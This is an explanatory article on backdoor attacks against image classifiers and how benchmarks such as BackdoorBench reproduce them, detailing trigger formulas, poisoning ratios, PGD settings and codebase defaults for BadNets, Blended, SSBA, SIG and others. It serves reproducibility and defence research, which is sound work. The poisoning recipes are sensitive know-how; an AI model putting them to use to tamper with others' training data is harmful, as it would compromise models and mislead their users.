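# Reproducing and comparing image backdoor attacks: default settings and benchmark protocols

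## Backdoor attacks and what a benchmark measures

An image classifier assigns a picture to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "airplane" or "frog". Modern classifiers are neural networks, which learn from thousands of labelled examples. A backdoor attack tampers with this learning so that the model classifies ordinary pictures normally but assigns pictures carrying a particular mark, the trigger, to a class the attacker chose in advance, the target class. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) gave an early demonstration in *BadNets*. They trained detectors of American traffic signs that misclassified more than 90% of stop signs as speed-limit signs when a small sticker-like image, such as a yellow square, appeared on them. On unmarked signs, average accuracy stayed within three percentage points of that of a detector trained without the backdoor.

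Few users of an image classifier build all of it themselves. They collect training images from the web, have a cloud service train the model, or download a finished one, and an attacker can plant a backdoor at any of these points. Researchers have published many such attacks since 2017, and papers that introduce a new attack commonly compare it with reimplementations of older ones. A benchmark makes this comparison on a larger scale and under one set of rules. Its makers reimplement a number of attacks, train models with them, and report how often the trigger works and how accurately the models classify images without it.

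### How the backdoor gets in

CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, is often used to test backdoor attacks. According to Krizhevsky, one of its creators, it has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images in ten classes, with 5,000 training and 1,000 test images per class. Suppose an attacker wants a network to classify every picture with a small black-and-white square in one corner as "airplane". The attacker picks 2,500 training images at random, pastes the square onto each and labels them all "airplane". The poisoning ratio, meaning poisoned training images divided by all training images, is then 2,500 / 50,000, or 5%. About 250 of the chosen images already showed airplanes, so about 2,250 images from the other classes now have a false label. The airplane class now has about 7,250 training images, and roughly a third of them carry the square. Someone then trains a network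 on the altered collection in the usual way.

Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce the loss, a number that grows as the network's answers depart from the labels. In a mislabelled picture of a frog, only the square predicts the label "airplane", because every training picture with the square has that label. The network can therefore lower its loss by linking the square to the class. Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019), in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, point to another reason the link forms. Images that the network gets wrong typically produce larger corrections to the weights, so the mislabelled pictures affect training more than their number suggests. The network still learns the ordinary task from the other 47,500 images.

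The stamped pictures in this example replace their originals. Gu and colleagues instead kept the originals and added stamped copies to the training set, so 2,500 poisoned pictures would make up 4.8% of a set of 52,500 rather than 5% of 50,000. The difference is small here, but it shows that even a percentage is ambiguous without its denominator.

The attacker also chooses which class each triggered picture should receive. *WaNet* (Nguyen and Tran, 2021) writes this as a function c(y) of the true class y. In an all-to-one attack, c(y) is the same class for every picture, as with the airplanes above. In an all-to-all attack, c(y) = y + 1, so each class moves to the next one on the list and the last moves to the first. *WaNet* traces both forms to *BadNets*, although the single-target experiments on handwritten digits in *BadNets* were narrower than today's all-to-one attack. Gu and colleagues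 ran a separate experiment for each of the 90 possible pairs, moving one digit to one other digit each time.

### The three scores

Clean accuracy is the share of untriggered test images that the model classifies correctly. It is informative only when compared with the clean accuracy of a model trained the same way without the attack. In *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints*, Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues (2026) measured 94.7% on CIFAR-10 for a ResNet-18, a widely used 18-layer network, trained without an attack. With a BadNets attack at a 5% ratio, clean accuracy was 94.5% and the trigger worked every time, so testing the model on ordinary images would not have revealed the attack.

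The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered test images that the model assigns to the target class. Turner and colleagues define it as

$$\text{ASR} = \Pr\left[f(T(x)) = t \mid y \neq t\right]$$

where x is a test image, y its true class, T the operation that adds the trigger, f the model and t the target class. The condition y ≠ t leaves out pictures that belong to the target class already, since a real airplane that comes out as "airplane" is no evidence of a backdoor. In the CIFAR-10 example the tester drops the 1,000 test airplanes and stamps the other 9,000 images. If the model labels 8,550 of them "airplane", the ASR is 95%.

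*BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, NeurIPS 2022) added robust accuracy, the share of triggered images that the model still assigns to their true class. Robust accuracy and the ASR cannot sum to more than 100% if real airplanes are excluded, because the model gives each image exactly one label. A triggered frog image counts towards the ASR if labeled an airplane, towards robust accuracy if labeled a frog, and towards neither if labeled something else, such as a deer. If the 450 images above on which the attack failed split into 300 correct answers and 150 other mistakes, robust accuracy is 3.3% and the sum is 98.3%. If all 10,000 test images were counted, a perfect backdoor would score 100% on attack success and 10% on robust accuracy, because each real airplane would count towards both.

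Robust accuracy is mainly useful for testing defences, because a defence may stop the trigger from producing "airplane" and still leave the frog misclassified. Wu and colleagues found that after most defences, attack success rate and robust accuracy summed to nearly 1 on CIFAR-10 and on GTSRB, a set of German traffic signs with 43 classes. On CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, which have 100 and 200 classes, the sums mostly fell short of 1. They attributed this to the number of classes, but ordinary error probably explains much of it too. Their standard network classified only 57.28% of Tiny ImageNet correctly without an attack, so a defence that removed every effect of the trigger would still leave a large gap.

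### What the attacker controls

In a label-changing attack, also called dirty-label, the attacker supplies pictures with false labels but does not control the training. *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2017) assumes an attacker who knows neither the model nor the rest of the training data. Around 50 poisoned pictures in a face-recognition set of about 600,000 were enough to give an ASR above 90%. The method's weakness is that a person who looks at the poisoned pictures can see that the labels are wrong.

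A clean-label attack poisons only pictures of the target class and leaves their labels correct. The US standards institute NIST (2025) considers this the more realistic case, since in many systems somebody other than the supplier labels the data. In malware detection, for example, anyone can submit a file, but antivirus software assigns the label. Keeping the labels correct makes the attack harder. If the attacker merely stamps the square on real airplanes, the network can recognise them by their wings without relying on the square. Turner and colleagues tried this, and even at 25% poisoning (presumably 25% of the target class, because a whole class is only 10% of CIFAR-10), the attack success rate exceeded 50% for only one class. Working clean-label attacks therefore also distort the pictures to make them harder to recognise, and NIST notes that they typically need more poisoned images.

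In a training-controlled attack, the attacker also runs or alters the training and delivers a finished model. WaNet, whose trigger is a slight warping of the whole picture, assumes an attacker with total control over training. Nguyen and Tran warped and relabelled a tenth of the training images. They applied a different, random warp to another fifth and left those labels correct, so that the network would respond only to the exact trigger warp. Such correctly labelled images are called cover samples. Some attacks use no data at all. DFBA, one of the ten attacks that Tajalli and colleagues tested, writes the backdoor directly into the model's weights, so it has no poisoning ratio.

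The boundaries are less clear in practice. BackdoorBench classifies BadNets as a pure data attack, and the method requires only stamping and relabelling images. But Gu and colleagues let their attacker change anything about the training, and for some digit attacks they adjusted the step size and batch size until training converged. Rebuilding BadNets with a fixed training recipe therefore gives the attacker less control over training than the original experiment did.

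A score obtained with one kind of access is weak evidence about an attack that has another. Tajalli and colleagues poisoned 0.3% of CIFAR-100 (150 images) with several attacks. BadNets, which changes labels, reached an ASR of 99.8%, and DFST, whose attacker has more control over training, reached 99.9%. Narcissus, a clean-label attack, reached 33.1%, but it was the only one of the three that had to use correctly labelled images from a single class. Tajalli and colleagues therefore warn against reading their results as a ranking of attack strength.

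The poisoning ratio also means different things for different attacks. On CIFAR-10, a label-changing attack at 5% poisons one image in twenty from every class, whereas a clean-label attack at 5% poisons half of the target class and cannot exceed 10%. That limit falls to 1% on CIFAR-100 and 0.5% on Tiny ImageNet. Comparing attacks that assume different kinds of access is still valid for studying the effect of access, such as how much an attacker loses by not controlling the labels, but it cannot show that one trigger design is better than another.

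### What an attack's name leaves open

Two groups can both report "BadNets on CIFAR-10" and have run quite different experiments. Wu and colleagues built *BackdoorBench* to address this problem. They wrote that new attacks and defences are published with too few comparisons, on too few models and datasets, partly because settings differ between papers and partly because older methods are hard to implement or reproduce. In the extended version, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024) wrote that the lack of a common standard causes "unfair comparisons or unreliable conclusions". That version covers 20 attacks and 32 defences, up from 8 and 9. Both versions exclude methods with so many steps and adjustable settings that the results are uncertain, so the benchmark omits the attacks that are hardest to reproduce.

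*Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues, 2020) had already given direct evidence for the complaint. It rebuilt four poisoning attacks, two of them backdoors, under conditions close to those of the original papers, then changed one condition at a time. The hidden-trigger backdoor, a clean-label attack whose poisoned pictures show no visible patch, succeeded 69% of the time on the small network of its original test, but as little as 18% of the time on a ResNet-18. Most of the differences between the original set-ups were incidental choices of experimental design, unrelated to what the attacker could do or wanted to achieve, so a benchmark can fairly remove them.

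A full configuration has to settle at least eight choices. The spread in the last column comes from published experiments.

| Choice | What to state | How far it can vary |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Pattern, position, any change between training and test | Gu and colleagues used both a single bright pixel and a pattern of several pixels |
| Trigger strength | Size, opacity or amplitude | Turner and colleagues showed one corner pattern at amplitudes from 16 to 255, the maximum |
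| Poisoning ratio | Number of poisoned images and the denominator | Wu and colleagues ran each attack at five ratios from 0.1% to 10% |
| Dataset | Images, resolution, number of classes | Adap-Patch, a patch attack built to evade detection inside the model, had an ASR of 92.2% on CIFAR-10 and 3.0% on CIFAR-100, both at 0.3% (Tajalli and colleagues) |
| Model | Exact architecture | BppAttack, which coarsens a picture's colours, had an ASR of 99.8% on ResNet-18, 59.5% on VGG16 and 3.5% on the transformer ViT-Small (Tajalli and colleagues) |
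| Training recipe | Optimiser, learning rate, length, random crops and flips | Crops and flips greatly weakened all four attacks that Schwarzschild and colleagues rebuilt |
| Random seed | Which images the attacker poisons, starting weights | Repeated runs often fluctuate widely, and the choice of images matters more at 1% than at 10% (Wu and colleagues) |
| Scoring rule | Which test images count, and with what trigger | Turner and colleagues trained with faint triggers and also tested with full-strength ones |

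Even after the first benchmarks appeared, evaluations remained inconsistent. Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences from 2018 to 2025 and found that experimental set-ups, scores and assumptions about the attacker varied too much for fair comparison. About 80% of the papers came with source code, so missing code can explain only part of the inconsistency. The choice of test data was also narrow, with over 73% of the defences tested on CIFAR-10 or MNIST (a set of handwritten digits) and only about 20% on the much harder ImageNet-1K.

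## Rebuilding attacks that add a trigger and change the label

BadNets, Blended, the low-frequency attack and SSBA (sample-specific backdoor attack) all change the label and differ mainly in the trigger. BadNets pastes a small patch, Blended mixes a second image faintly into the whole picture, the low-frequency attack adds a smooth computed pattern, and SSBA uses a neural network to add different noise to each picture.

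Today's codebases mostly run these attacks on CIFAR-10, but of the four original papers, only the one on the low-frequency attack used that dataset. The CIFAR-10 settings for the other three attacks come from later work, so a rebuild that uses a codebase's defaults may differ greatly from the original experiment.

The *Supplementary Material of BackdoorBench*, by Wu, Chen and colleagues, explains how they chose the benchmark's defaults for all four attacks. Where an original paper recommended a value, they kept it. Otherwise they searched for a value that gave results close to the published ones on the same dataset, with a similar network and the same poisoning ratio, and then used that value everywhere. They did not tune each attack separately, partly because of the resources required and partly because the best score after a long search would hide how sensitive an attack is to its settings.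 However, the original papers for BadNets, Blended and SSBA contain no CIFAR-10 result to match, so the CIFAR-10 defaults for these attacks must rest on later papers, other datasets or judgement.

### BadNets

A patch attack overwrites a few pixels and leaves the others alone. Let x be the picture, t an image of the same size that holds the trigger, and m a mask that equals 1 where the trigger goes and 0 everywhere else. The triggered picture is

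$$x' = (1-m)\odot x + m\odot t$$

where ⊙ means multiplication pixel by pixel. With a 3×3 patch on a 32×32 picture, the mask has nine ones and 1,015 zeros, so the attack changes 0.9% of the pixels.

*Rethinking the Backdoor Attacks' Triggers* (Zeng, Park and colleagues, 2021) and *TrojanZoo* (Pang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020), a codebase for testing attacks and defences, define the mask the other way round, with 1 on the pixels to keep. Anyone who moves a mask between codebases with opposite conventions without inverting it will cover everything except the corner with the trigger image.

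On MNIST, Gu and colleagues used either one bright pixel or a small bright pattern, such as an x, in the bottom-right corner as the trigger. They chose that corner after checking that it is always dark in untouched digits, so no clean picture could set off the backdoor by accident. That reason does not apply to colour photographs, where a bright sky or a white background can fill a corner, and they never tested a white square on CIFAR-10. They varied the share of poisoned pictures in the training set and noted that the attack still worked at only 10%. With the one-pixel trigger, the attack failed on at most 0.09% of triggered test images for any of the 90 digit pairs. In the all-to-all version, it failed on 0.56% on average.

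Their traffic-sign experiment is even less like a CIFAR-10 benchmark. The network was a detector, which has to find the sign in a street scene before classifying it, and the dataset had 8,612 images in three broad classes. Besides the yellow square, which worked on 90.3% of stop signs, they tried pictures of a bomb (94.2%) and a flower (93.7%), each about the size of a sticky note on the sign.

The 3×3 white square later became the standard BadNets trigger. *Invisible Backdoor Attack with Sample-Specific Triggers* (Li, Li et al., 2020), which introduced SSBA, used it as its example when describing BadNets. BackdoorBench then made it a default, with a pure white square flush against the bottom-right corner and class 0 ("airplane" on CIFAR-10) as the target.

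Even this precise description leaves choices open, such as whether to poison images already in the target class. Li and colleagues describe BadNets as drawing only on the other classes, whereas Gu and colleagues, in their all-to-all attack, drew from the whole training set. At a 10% poisoning ratio on CIFAR-10, excluding the target class gives 5,000 false labels, and including it gives about 4,500.

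Another choice is when to add the patch. Training code usually flips and crops pictures at random. If the patch is added before a random left-right flip, half of the poisoned pictures end up with the square in the bottom-left corner, and a crop can cut it off. If it is added afterwards, it always sits where the tester will later put it. A rebuilt attack with the right patch and ratio can therefore still train on different pictures from the original. Li, Ya and colleagues (2023) let users insert the trigger at any point in this sequence in *BackdoorBox*, a Python toolbox of attacks and defences, and report that most other implementations allow it only at the end.

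### Patch size and image size

A patch of fixed size covers a smaller share of a larger image. The 3×3 square covers 0.9% of a 32×32 image, 0.2% of a 64×64 image from Tiny ImageNet and 0.02% of a 224×224 image, a common size for ImageNet. To keep its share at 0.9%, the square would have to grow to 6×6 in the 64×64 image and 21×21 in the 224×224 image.

Researchers have usually made some such adjustment, but it is easy to miss. Gu and colleagues scaled each sticker to its sign using the sign outlines in their dataset, but could not correct for the sign's angle. For their own BadNets baseline on 224×224 images, Li and colleagues used a 20×20 white square with a line across it, which takes up almost the same share of the image's width as a 3×3 square on CIFAR-10. Wu and colleagues enlarged the BadNets trigger for Tiny ImageNet. They found that the attack was weaker on CIFAR-100 and GTSRB than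 on CIFAR-10 but recovered on Tiny ImageNet, and they attributed the recovery to the larger patch.

Their list of settings nevertheless gives 3×3 as the only BadNets pattern. BackdoorBench's script for drawing the square takes the image size, the square size and the two margins as separate inputs, so a user who changes only the image size still gets a three-pixel square. The patch's final size also depends on when the image is resized. Pasting a 3×3 square onto a CIFAR-10 picture and then enlarging the picture to 224×224 produces a patch 21 pixels wide, possibly with blurred edges, while pasting the square after enlarging leaves it only 3 pixels wide.

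### Blended

Blended replaces the hard-edged patch with a faint overlay. Chen and colleagues define it as a weighted average of the picture x and a trigger image t:

$$x' = (1-\alpha)\,x + \alpha\,t$$

The number α, between 0 and 1, is the opacity of the trigger. For example, suppose a blue pixel has red, green and blue values of 60, 120 and 200 on the usual scale from 0 to 255, and the trigger image is white at that point (255 in all three channels). At α = 0.2, the new red value is 0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 255 = 99. Green becomes 147 and blue becomes 211, so the pixel is paler but still blue. A black part of the trigger would darken the original pixel to 48, 96 and 160. No value can change by more than α × 255, which is 51 levels at α = 0.2.

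The patch and the overlay are two ends of one formula, which Chen and colleagues also used for a third kind of attack with half-transparent glasses:

$$x' = (1-\alpha m)\odot x + \alpha m\odot t$$

A small mask with α = 1 gives BadNets. A mask of ones everywhere with α = 0.2 gives Blended.

The original experiments used a face set of about 600,000 video frames of 1,283 people, with at least 100 frames per person. Chen and colleagues trained a DeepID network on it from scratch. They added between 115 and 1,154 poisoned pictures, blending in either a Hello Kitty cartoon or a pattern of random coloured pixels. These counts were probably chosen as 0.1% to 1% of the 115,470 pictures drawn in each pass through the data (90 per person). They are 0.02% to 0.19% of the full face set.

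Chen and colleagues also used two opacities, a low one in training to hide the trigger from anyone inspecting the data and a higher one at test time to make it work more reliably. The Hello Kitty trigger had an opacity of 0.02 or 0.05 in training and 0.1 or 0.2 at test time. With 115 poisoned pictures, a training opacity of 0.02 and a test opacity of 0.2, the attack succeeded on 83.0% of pictures. With 1,154 poisoned pictures and a training opacity of 0.05, it succeeded on 99.99%. They accepted a prediction only when the network's confidence was above 0.85, which is stricter than taking the most likely class.

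BackdoorBench kept Hello Kitty and lists a single opacity of 0.2. The original paper used that value for testing with Hello Kitty and for training with the random pattern. In its training data, Hello Kitty shifted a pixel by at most 5 or 13 levels, compared with 51 under the benchmark's default. Chen and colleagues showed a face with Hello Kitty at 0.2 and remarked that the cartoon was clearly visible as a watermark. The benchmark's Blended attack is thus stronger and more conspicuous than the one in the face experiments, and its results provide little evidence about whether a trigger too faint to notice would work on CIFAR-10.

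The name "Blended" does not always refer to a whole-image overlay either. Li and colleagues' Blended baseline used the same 20×20 corner square as their BadNets baseline, and they gave its transparency as 10%. Their measurements show that they meant 10% opacity, because the largest change to any pixel averaged 23.4 levels on ImageNet, just under the 25.5 that 10% opacity allows. A white square with 90% opacity would change dark pixels by up to 229.5 levels. The faint square reached an ASR of 95.8% on ImageNet, compared with 99.7% for the solid BadNets square.

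### The low-frequency attack

Photographs mostly change gradually from one pixel to the next. Abrupt changes, such as the edge of a pasted square, show up as high frequencies when software breaks a picture into waves. Zeng and colleagues found such high-frequency traces in all the earlier triggers they examined, including BadNets and Blended. They trained a detector that caught 98.5% of triggered pictures on average, and then designed a trigger without these traces.

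Their method needs an ordinary classifier, trained on clean data, before the poisoning starts. It begins with an empty trigger r and a random target class and repeats the following steps:

1. For each picture that the classifier does not yet assign to the target class, compute the small change that would push it towards that class.
2. Blur this change with a low-pass filter, which removes the high frequencies, and add it to r. Then filter r again.
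3. Add r to a sample of pictures and count how many the classifier now gets wrong.
4. Make the most common wrong answer the new target class, and stop once the error rate is high enough.

The search therefore selects the trigger and the target class together. On GTSRB, it selected class 1. Fixing the target in advance, as a benchmark must do to use the same target for every attack, omits part of the method and may produce a weaker trigger.

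The way the trigger enters the picture also differs from ordinary addition. Adding r can push a pixel outside the valid range from 0 to 1, and most code simply cuts off the excess. Zeng and colleagues instead rescale the values so that they fit:

$$x' = M(x + \lambda r)$$

Here λ sets the strength and M maps the lowest value to 0 and the highest to 1. If the sum runs from −0.05 to 1.05, a pixel at 0.20 moves to 0.25 / 1.10 = 0.23, whereas clipping would leave it at 0.20. Rescaling each picture separately would also increase the contrast of low-contrast pictures, and the network could then learn the contrast as part of the trigger. A rebuild should therefore copy the rescaling or state that it clips instead.

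With a ratio of 10% and a small convolutional network, the attack reached an ASR of 97.25% on CIFAR-10, and clean accuracy fell from 85.50% to 84.54%. On GTSRB the ASR was 97.86%. Zeng and colleagues justified the ratio as standard in earlier attack papers. The search for the trigger mattered a great deal. When they instead used blurred versions of random patches and natural images as triggers, the average ASR was 75.54% and clean accuracy dropped to 76.29%. A rebuild that uses any blurred pattern as a "low-frequency" trigger is testing that weaker version.

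BackdoorBench describes its version as a filtered universal adversarial perturbation, meaning a single pattern that makes a clean model misclassify many pictures. Its settings include 100 sample pictures, at most 50 rounds, and up to 200 steps of DeepFool, a method that looks for the smallest change that alters a classifier's answer. Zeng and colleagues' printed algorithm follows the gradient of the loss towards the target and does not mention DeepFool. The benchmark also sets a "fooling rate" of 0.2, but Wu and colleagues do not say whether the pattern must fool 20% of pictures or may fail on 20%. The two readings give very different stopping points, so anyone generating a new trigger should check the code.

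### SSBA

The other three attacks use one trigger for all pictures. Li and colleagues argued that many defences succeed only because a defender can look for what the poisoned pictures have in common. SSBA therefore gives each picture its own trigger.

The attack borrows a technique for hiding messages in images. An encoder network takes a picture and a short string, such as the name of the target class, and returns a copy of the picture with the string hidden in it. The attacker trains the encoder together with a decoder network that reads the string back, so that the encoder learns to hide the string in a form the decoder can recover, with little visible change to the picture. The attacker then runs the encoder on the pictures to be poisoned and relabels them as the target class. The victim's classifier learns to associate the hidden traces with that class, without receiving the string.

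Li and colleagues tested SSBA on 200 ImageNet classes, with 100,000 training images, and on 100 celebrities from the face dataset MS-Celeb-1M, with 38,000 images in total. All images were 224×224. They poisoned 10% of the training set, chose class 0 as the target and trained a ResNet-18. The ASR was 99.5% on ImageNet and 100% on the faces, and clean accuracy fell by less than one percentage point on both. To test how specific the triggers were, they added the noise made for one image to another. The ASR dropped to 23.3% on ImageNet but stayed at 98.1% on the faces, perhaps because faces resemble one another. A rebuild that computes the noise once and reuses it to save time is therefore a different attack, and it is much weaker on varied images.

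Training the encoder takes the most time. Li and colleagues ran 140,000 steps with 16 pictures each, which took 7 hours 35 minutes on ImageNet and 3 hours 40 minutes on the faces. Encoding took another 0.2 seconds per picture, or about 33 minutes for the 10,000 poisoned ImageNet pictures. They showed that an encoder can be reused on another dataset, as one trained on faces gave an ASR of 99.4% on ImageNet without further training. They limited this reuse to pictures of the same size, so their 224×224 encoders don't help with CIFAR-10.

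BackdoorBench adopted 140,000 steps, or about 45 passes through the CIFAR-10 training set, for the stage that precedes the attack proper. The attack scripts in its repository skip this stage and only train the classifier. The maintainers say this is because of the time involved, and they offer ready-made SSBA and low-frequency samples to download, along with clean models for generating new ones. Downloading the samples saves hours and removes one source of variation between laboratories. However, two groups that train on SSBA samples from the same encoder can report the same result without either having rebuilt the trigger, so their agreement confirms only the classifier training and the scoring.

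Downloads can also become unavailable. The repository's shared link to its backdoored models once stopped working, and the maintainers had to post a new one. A group using these files should keep a copy and record which version it used. Anyone who wants a different hidden string or an image size that the downloads don't cover still has to train an encoder.

### Defaults in four codebases

*BackdoorBox* and *TrojanZoo* cover only some of these attacks, as does the introductory guide to *BackdoorMBTI* (2024), a toolkit for images, sound and text. *BackdoorBox* includes BadNets, Blended and SSBA (listed as ISSBA), but no low-frequency attack. According to the project's description, reproduced on ecosyste.ms, *BackdoorBox* has no user manual, and users find the settings for each attack in its example scripts. The table gives the values from the benchmark's settings list, the worked BadNets example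 in the *BackdoorBox* paper, the main CIFAR-10 experiments in *TrojanZoo*, and the image example in BackdoorMBTI's *Getting Started* guide.

| Codebase and attack | Trigger | Position | Opacity | Poisoning ratio | Target class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BackdoorBench, BadNets | 3×3 white square | Bottom right, no margin | 100% | Five ratios, 0.1% to 10% | 0 |
| BackdoorBench, Blended | Hello Kitty | Whole picture | 20% | Same five | 0 |
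| BackdoorBench, low-frequency | Smooth computed pattern | Whole picture | Added to the pixels | Same five | 0 |
| BackdoorBench, SSBA | Noise from a trained encoder | Whole picture | Added to the pixels | Same five | 0 |
| BackdoorBox, BadNets | 3×3 white square | Bottom right, no margin | 100% | 5% | 1 |
| TrojanZoo, BadNets | 3×3 patch | Fixed in advance | 20% | See its appendix of defaults | See its appendix of defaults |
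| TrojanZoo, attack of Chen and colleagues | 3×3 patch | Random in each picture | 20% | See its appendix of defaults | See its appendix of defaults |
| BackdoorMBTI, BadNets | Patch from an image file | Bottom right | No separate setting | 10% | 0 |

BackdoorBench and BackdoorBox use the same BadNets trigger but different target classes. If a model was trained to classify triggered images as "airplane" and the tester counts predictions of "automobile" (class 1 on CIFAR-10), the attack success rate (ASR) will be close to zero, which makes the mismatch easy to spot. A difference in poisoning ratio is harder to notice, since both 5% and 10% can give a high ASR.

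In the *TrojanZoo* experiments, the usual setting of α = 0.8 means a trigger with 20% opacity, although the printed formula implies 80%. Pang and colleagues call α "transparency", but the formula multiplies the trigger by α, so 0.8 would produce a nearly solid patch. Their results fit only the 20% reading. On a ten-class subset of ImageNet, a 3×3 BadNets patch at α = 0 reached an ASR of 90.0%, which would be impossible if α = 0 made the patch vanish. A larger 7×7 patch at α = 0.8 reached only 11.4%. Someone who put 0.8 into the printed formula would get a much more visible trigger and should not expect to reproduce the 72.4% that Pang and colleagues report for BadNets on CIFAR-10.

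BackdoorBench and *TrojanZoo* both cite the same paper by Chen and colleagues but implement different attacks from it. BackdoorBench uses the Hello Kitty overlay. *TrojanZoo* adapts the idea of a movable accessory, such as glasses that the attacker can place wherever they look natural, into a small patch that changes position from picture to picture during training. On CIFAR-10, with a 3×3 patch at 20% opacity, this version had an ASR of 11.5%, close to the 10% expected from guessing among ten classes. That result is not evidence about the Hello Kitty overlay. In BackdoorMBTI's guide, the example that uses the attack name "blend" poisons recordings of spoken commands, not pictures.

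## Rebuilding attacks that keep the correct label

BadNets, Blended, the low-frequency attack and SSBA all rely on false labels. A clean-label attack keeps the correct labels, so the network can recognise a real airplane by its wings and ignore the trigger. *Narcissus* (Zeng, Pan and colleagues, 2022) found that a plain trigger on correctly labelled CIFAR-10 pictures works only when the attacker poisons an extreme share of the target class, such as 70%.

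A clean-label attacker has to make the trigger easier to learn than the picture's content. The label-consistent attack does this by distorting the picture's ordinary features. SIG adds a sine-wave pattern to the whole picture and poisons a large share of the target class's training images. Narcissus computes a trigger that already pushes a classifier toward the target class.

### The label-consistent attack

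The attacker first trains a separate classifier. For each picture x to be poisoned, with its correct label y, the attacker then looks for a nearby picture that this classifier gets badly wrong:

$$x_{\text{adv}} = \arg\max_{\lVert x'-x\rVert_p \le \varepsilon} L(x', y, \theta)$$

L is the loss, θ is the weights of the separate classifier, and ε limits the size of the change, measured in the p-norm. The usual search method, projected gradient descent (PGD), moves the picture a small step in the direction that raises the loss, brings it back within the limit if the change exceeds ε, and repeats. The attacker then stamps the trigger on the result and keeps the label. A person still sees an airplane, but the picture now contains features of some other class, so the trigger predicts the label more reliably than the rest of the picture does.

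Turner and colleagues checked that this happens. During training, their network fitted the poisoned pictures well, but its loss on the same pictures without the trigger stayed high. They also tried random noise in place of PGD. A little noise helped the attack but a lot hurt it, probably because a network trained with the trigger only on featureless pictures never learns to rely on it when other features strongly indicate another class.

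For CIFAR-10, they used 100 PGD steps, an ε of 300 in the ℓ2 norm (the square root of the summed squared changes, with pixel values from 0 to 255) and a step size of 1.5ε/100, or 4.5. They computed the changes on an adversarially trained classifier, which is trained to resist such changes. Wu and colleagues list the BackdoorBench defaults as 100 steps, α = 1.5 and ε = 8, which need some interpretation.

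- **The limit ε.** A 32×32 colour picture has 3,072 values, so an ℓ2 limit of 300 allows a typical change of 300/√3072, or 5.4 levels per value. An ℓ2 limit of 8 would allow only 0.14 levels, too little to mislead a classifier. The benchmark's 8 is therefore almost certainly a cap of 8 levels on every value (the ℓ∞ norm). The two limits allow changes of similar overall size, but only the ℓ2 limit lets a few pixels change a lot.
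- **The step α.** In the original, 1.5 is a multiplier. With ε = 8 it would give steps of 0.12 levels. If α is itself the step size, each step is 1.5 levels and the search can reach the cap in six steps. The settings list does not settle which is meant, so a rebuild should follow the code.

The written description of the label-consistent attack in the same supplement also causes confusion because it fits the hidden-trigger backdoor instead. Wu and colleagues say the attack makes a clean model's internal features for a target-class picture resemble those for a picture of another class with the trigger on it. The original label-consistent attack uses no such second picture when it computes its adversarial changes.

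The settings list also gives no trigger pattern for this attack, although the pattern can determine whether the attack works. Turner and colleagues first used a 3×3 black-and-white pattern in one corner, but it became essentially ineffective when they trained with random flips and two-pixel crops. Copying the pattern to all four corners, suitably mirrored, made the attack effective again, and it then worked better with flips and crops than without them.

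The benchmark's version seems to need more poisoned images than the original. Turner and colleagues needed only 75 poisoned images to exceed an ASR of 50% on half of the classes, using a fully visible trigger and no flips or crops. Wu and colleagues report an ASR of 18.6% with 250 images and 90.6% with 500, for the airplane class alone. The networks and training recipes also differ, so the gap cannot be attributed to the PGD settings.

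### SIG

Barni, Kallas and Tondi (2019), in *A new Backdoor Attack in CNNs by training set corruption*, left the picture's own features alone and added a faint signal to all of it. For colour pictures they used a sine wave:

$$v(i,j) = \Delta \sin\!\left(\frac{2\pi j f}{m}\right)$$

Here i is the row, j the column, m the number of columns, Δ the amplitude and f the number of complete waves across the picture. The value does not depend on i, so every row receives the same values and the trigger looks like soft vertical stripes. On a picture 32 pixels wide with f = 6, each wave is 5.3 pixels long. With Δ = 20, the first four columns of that picture change by about +18, +14, −8 and −20 levels in all three colour channels. The same f gives a coarser texture on a wider picture, with stripes 37 pixels apart at a width of 224 pixels.

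The original experiment trained LeNet-5, a small early network, on the 16 largest classes of the German traffic sign dataset, with about 1,000 training pictures each. Barni and colleagues poisoned 20% of the target class with Δ = 20 and f = 6, and found the stripes almost invisible. They often needed stronger stripes at test time. As they raised the test amplitude, success rose from 39% to 87% for one speed-limit sign and from 26% to 78% for a danger sign. These figures average only the seven classes on which the attack worked best, so they overstate its success compared with an ASR over all classes.

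BackdoorBench keeps f = 6 but sets Δ to 40, twice the amplitude of the original training wave. Barni and colleagues suggested training with 40 for a different signal, a brightness ramp across the dark background of handwritten digits. The benchmark's SIG attack is therefore more visible than the original attack on traffic signs, and its high scores do not show that nearly invisible stripes would work as well. Raising the frequency also made the attack stronger in the benchmark's tests.

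### One ratio, two denominators

Turner and colleagues poisoned 0.4%, 1.5%, 6%, 25% and 100% of the target class, which on CIFAR-10 means 20, 75, 300, 1,250 and 5,000 images. Someone who read the 6% as a share of the whole training set would poison 3,000 images instead of 300. The paper reports 75 images as 1.5% of a class in the main text but as 0.15% of the whole training set in an appendix that reproduces BadNets.

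The share of the training set that is poisoned equals the share of the target class that is poisoned multiplied by that class's share of the training set. In the original SIG experiment, poisoning 20% of one of the 16 classes means poisoning about 1.25% of the data. A clean-label attack can poison at most the whole target class. For each of the five poisoning ratios in BackdoorBench, the table gives the share of the target class that the attacker would have to poison.

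| Dataset | One class as a share of the training set | 10% | 5% | 1% | 0.5% | 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10% | Whole class | 50% | 10% | 5% | 1% |
| CIFAR-100 | 1% | Impossible | Impossible | Whole class | 50% | 10% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 0.5% | Impossible | Impossible | Impossible | Whole class | 20% |
| ImageNet-1K | About 0.1% | Impossible | Impossible | Impossible | Impossible | About the whole class |

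At each of the five ratios, at least one of the four datasets has no clean pictures left in the target class. GTSRB's classes differ in size, so its maximum ratio also depends on the target class. Wu and colleagues note that clean-label attacks may not apply at high ratios. They planned sensitivity tests for BadNets, SIG and a third attack on both CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, but there are no SIG results for GTSRB, probably for this reason.

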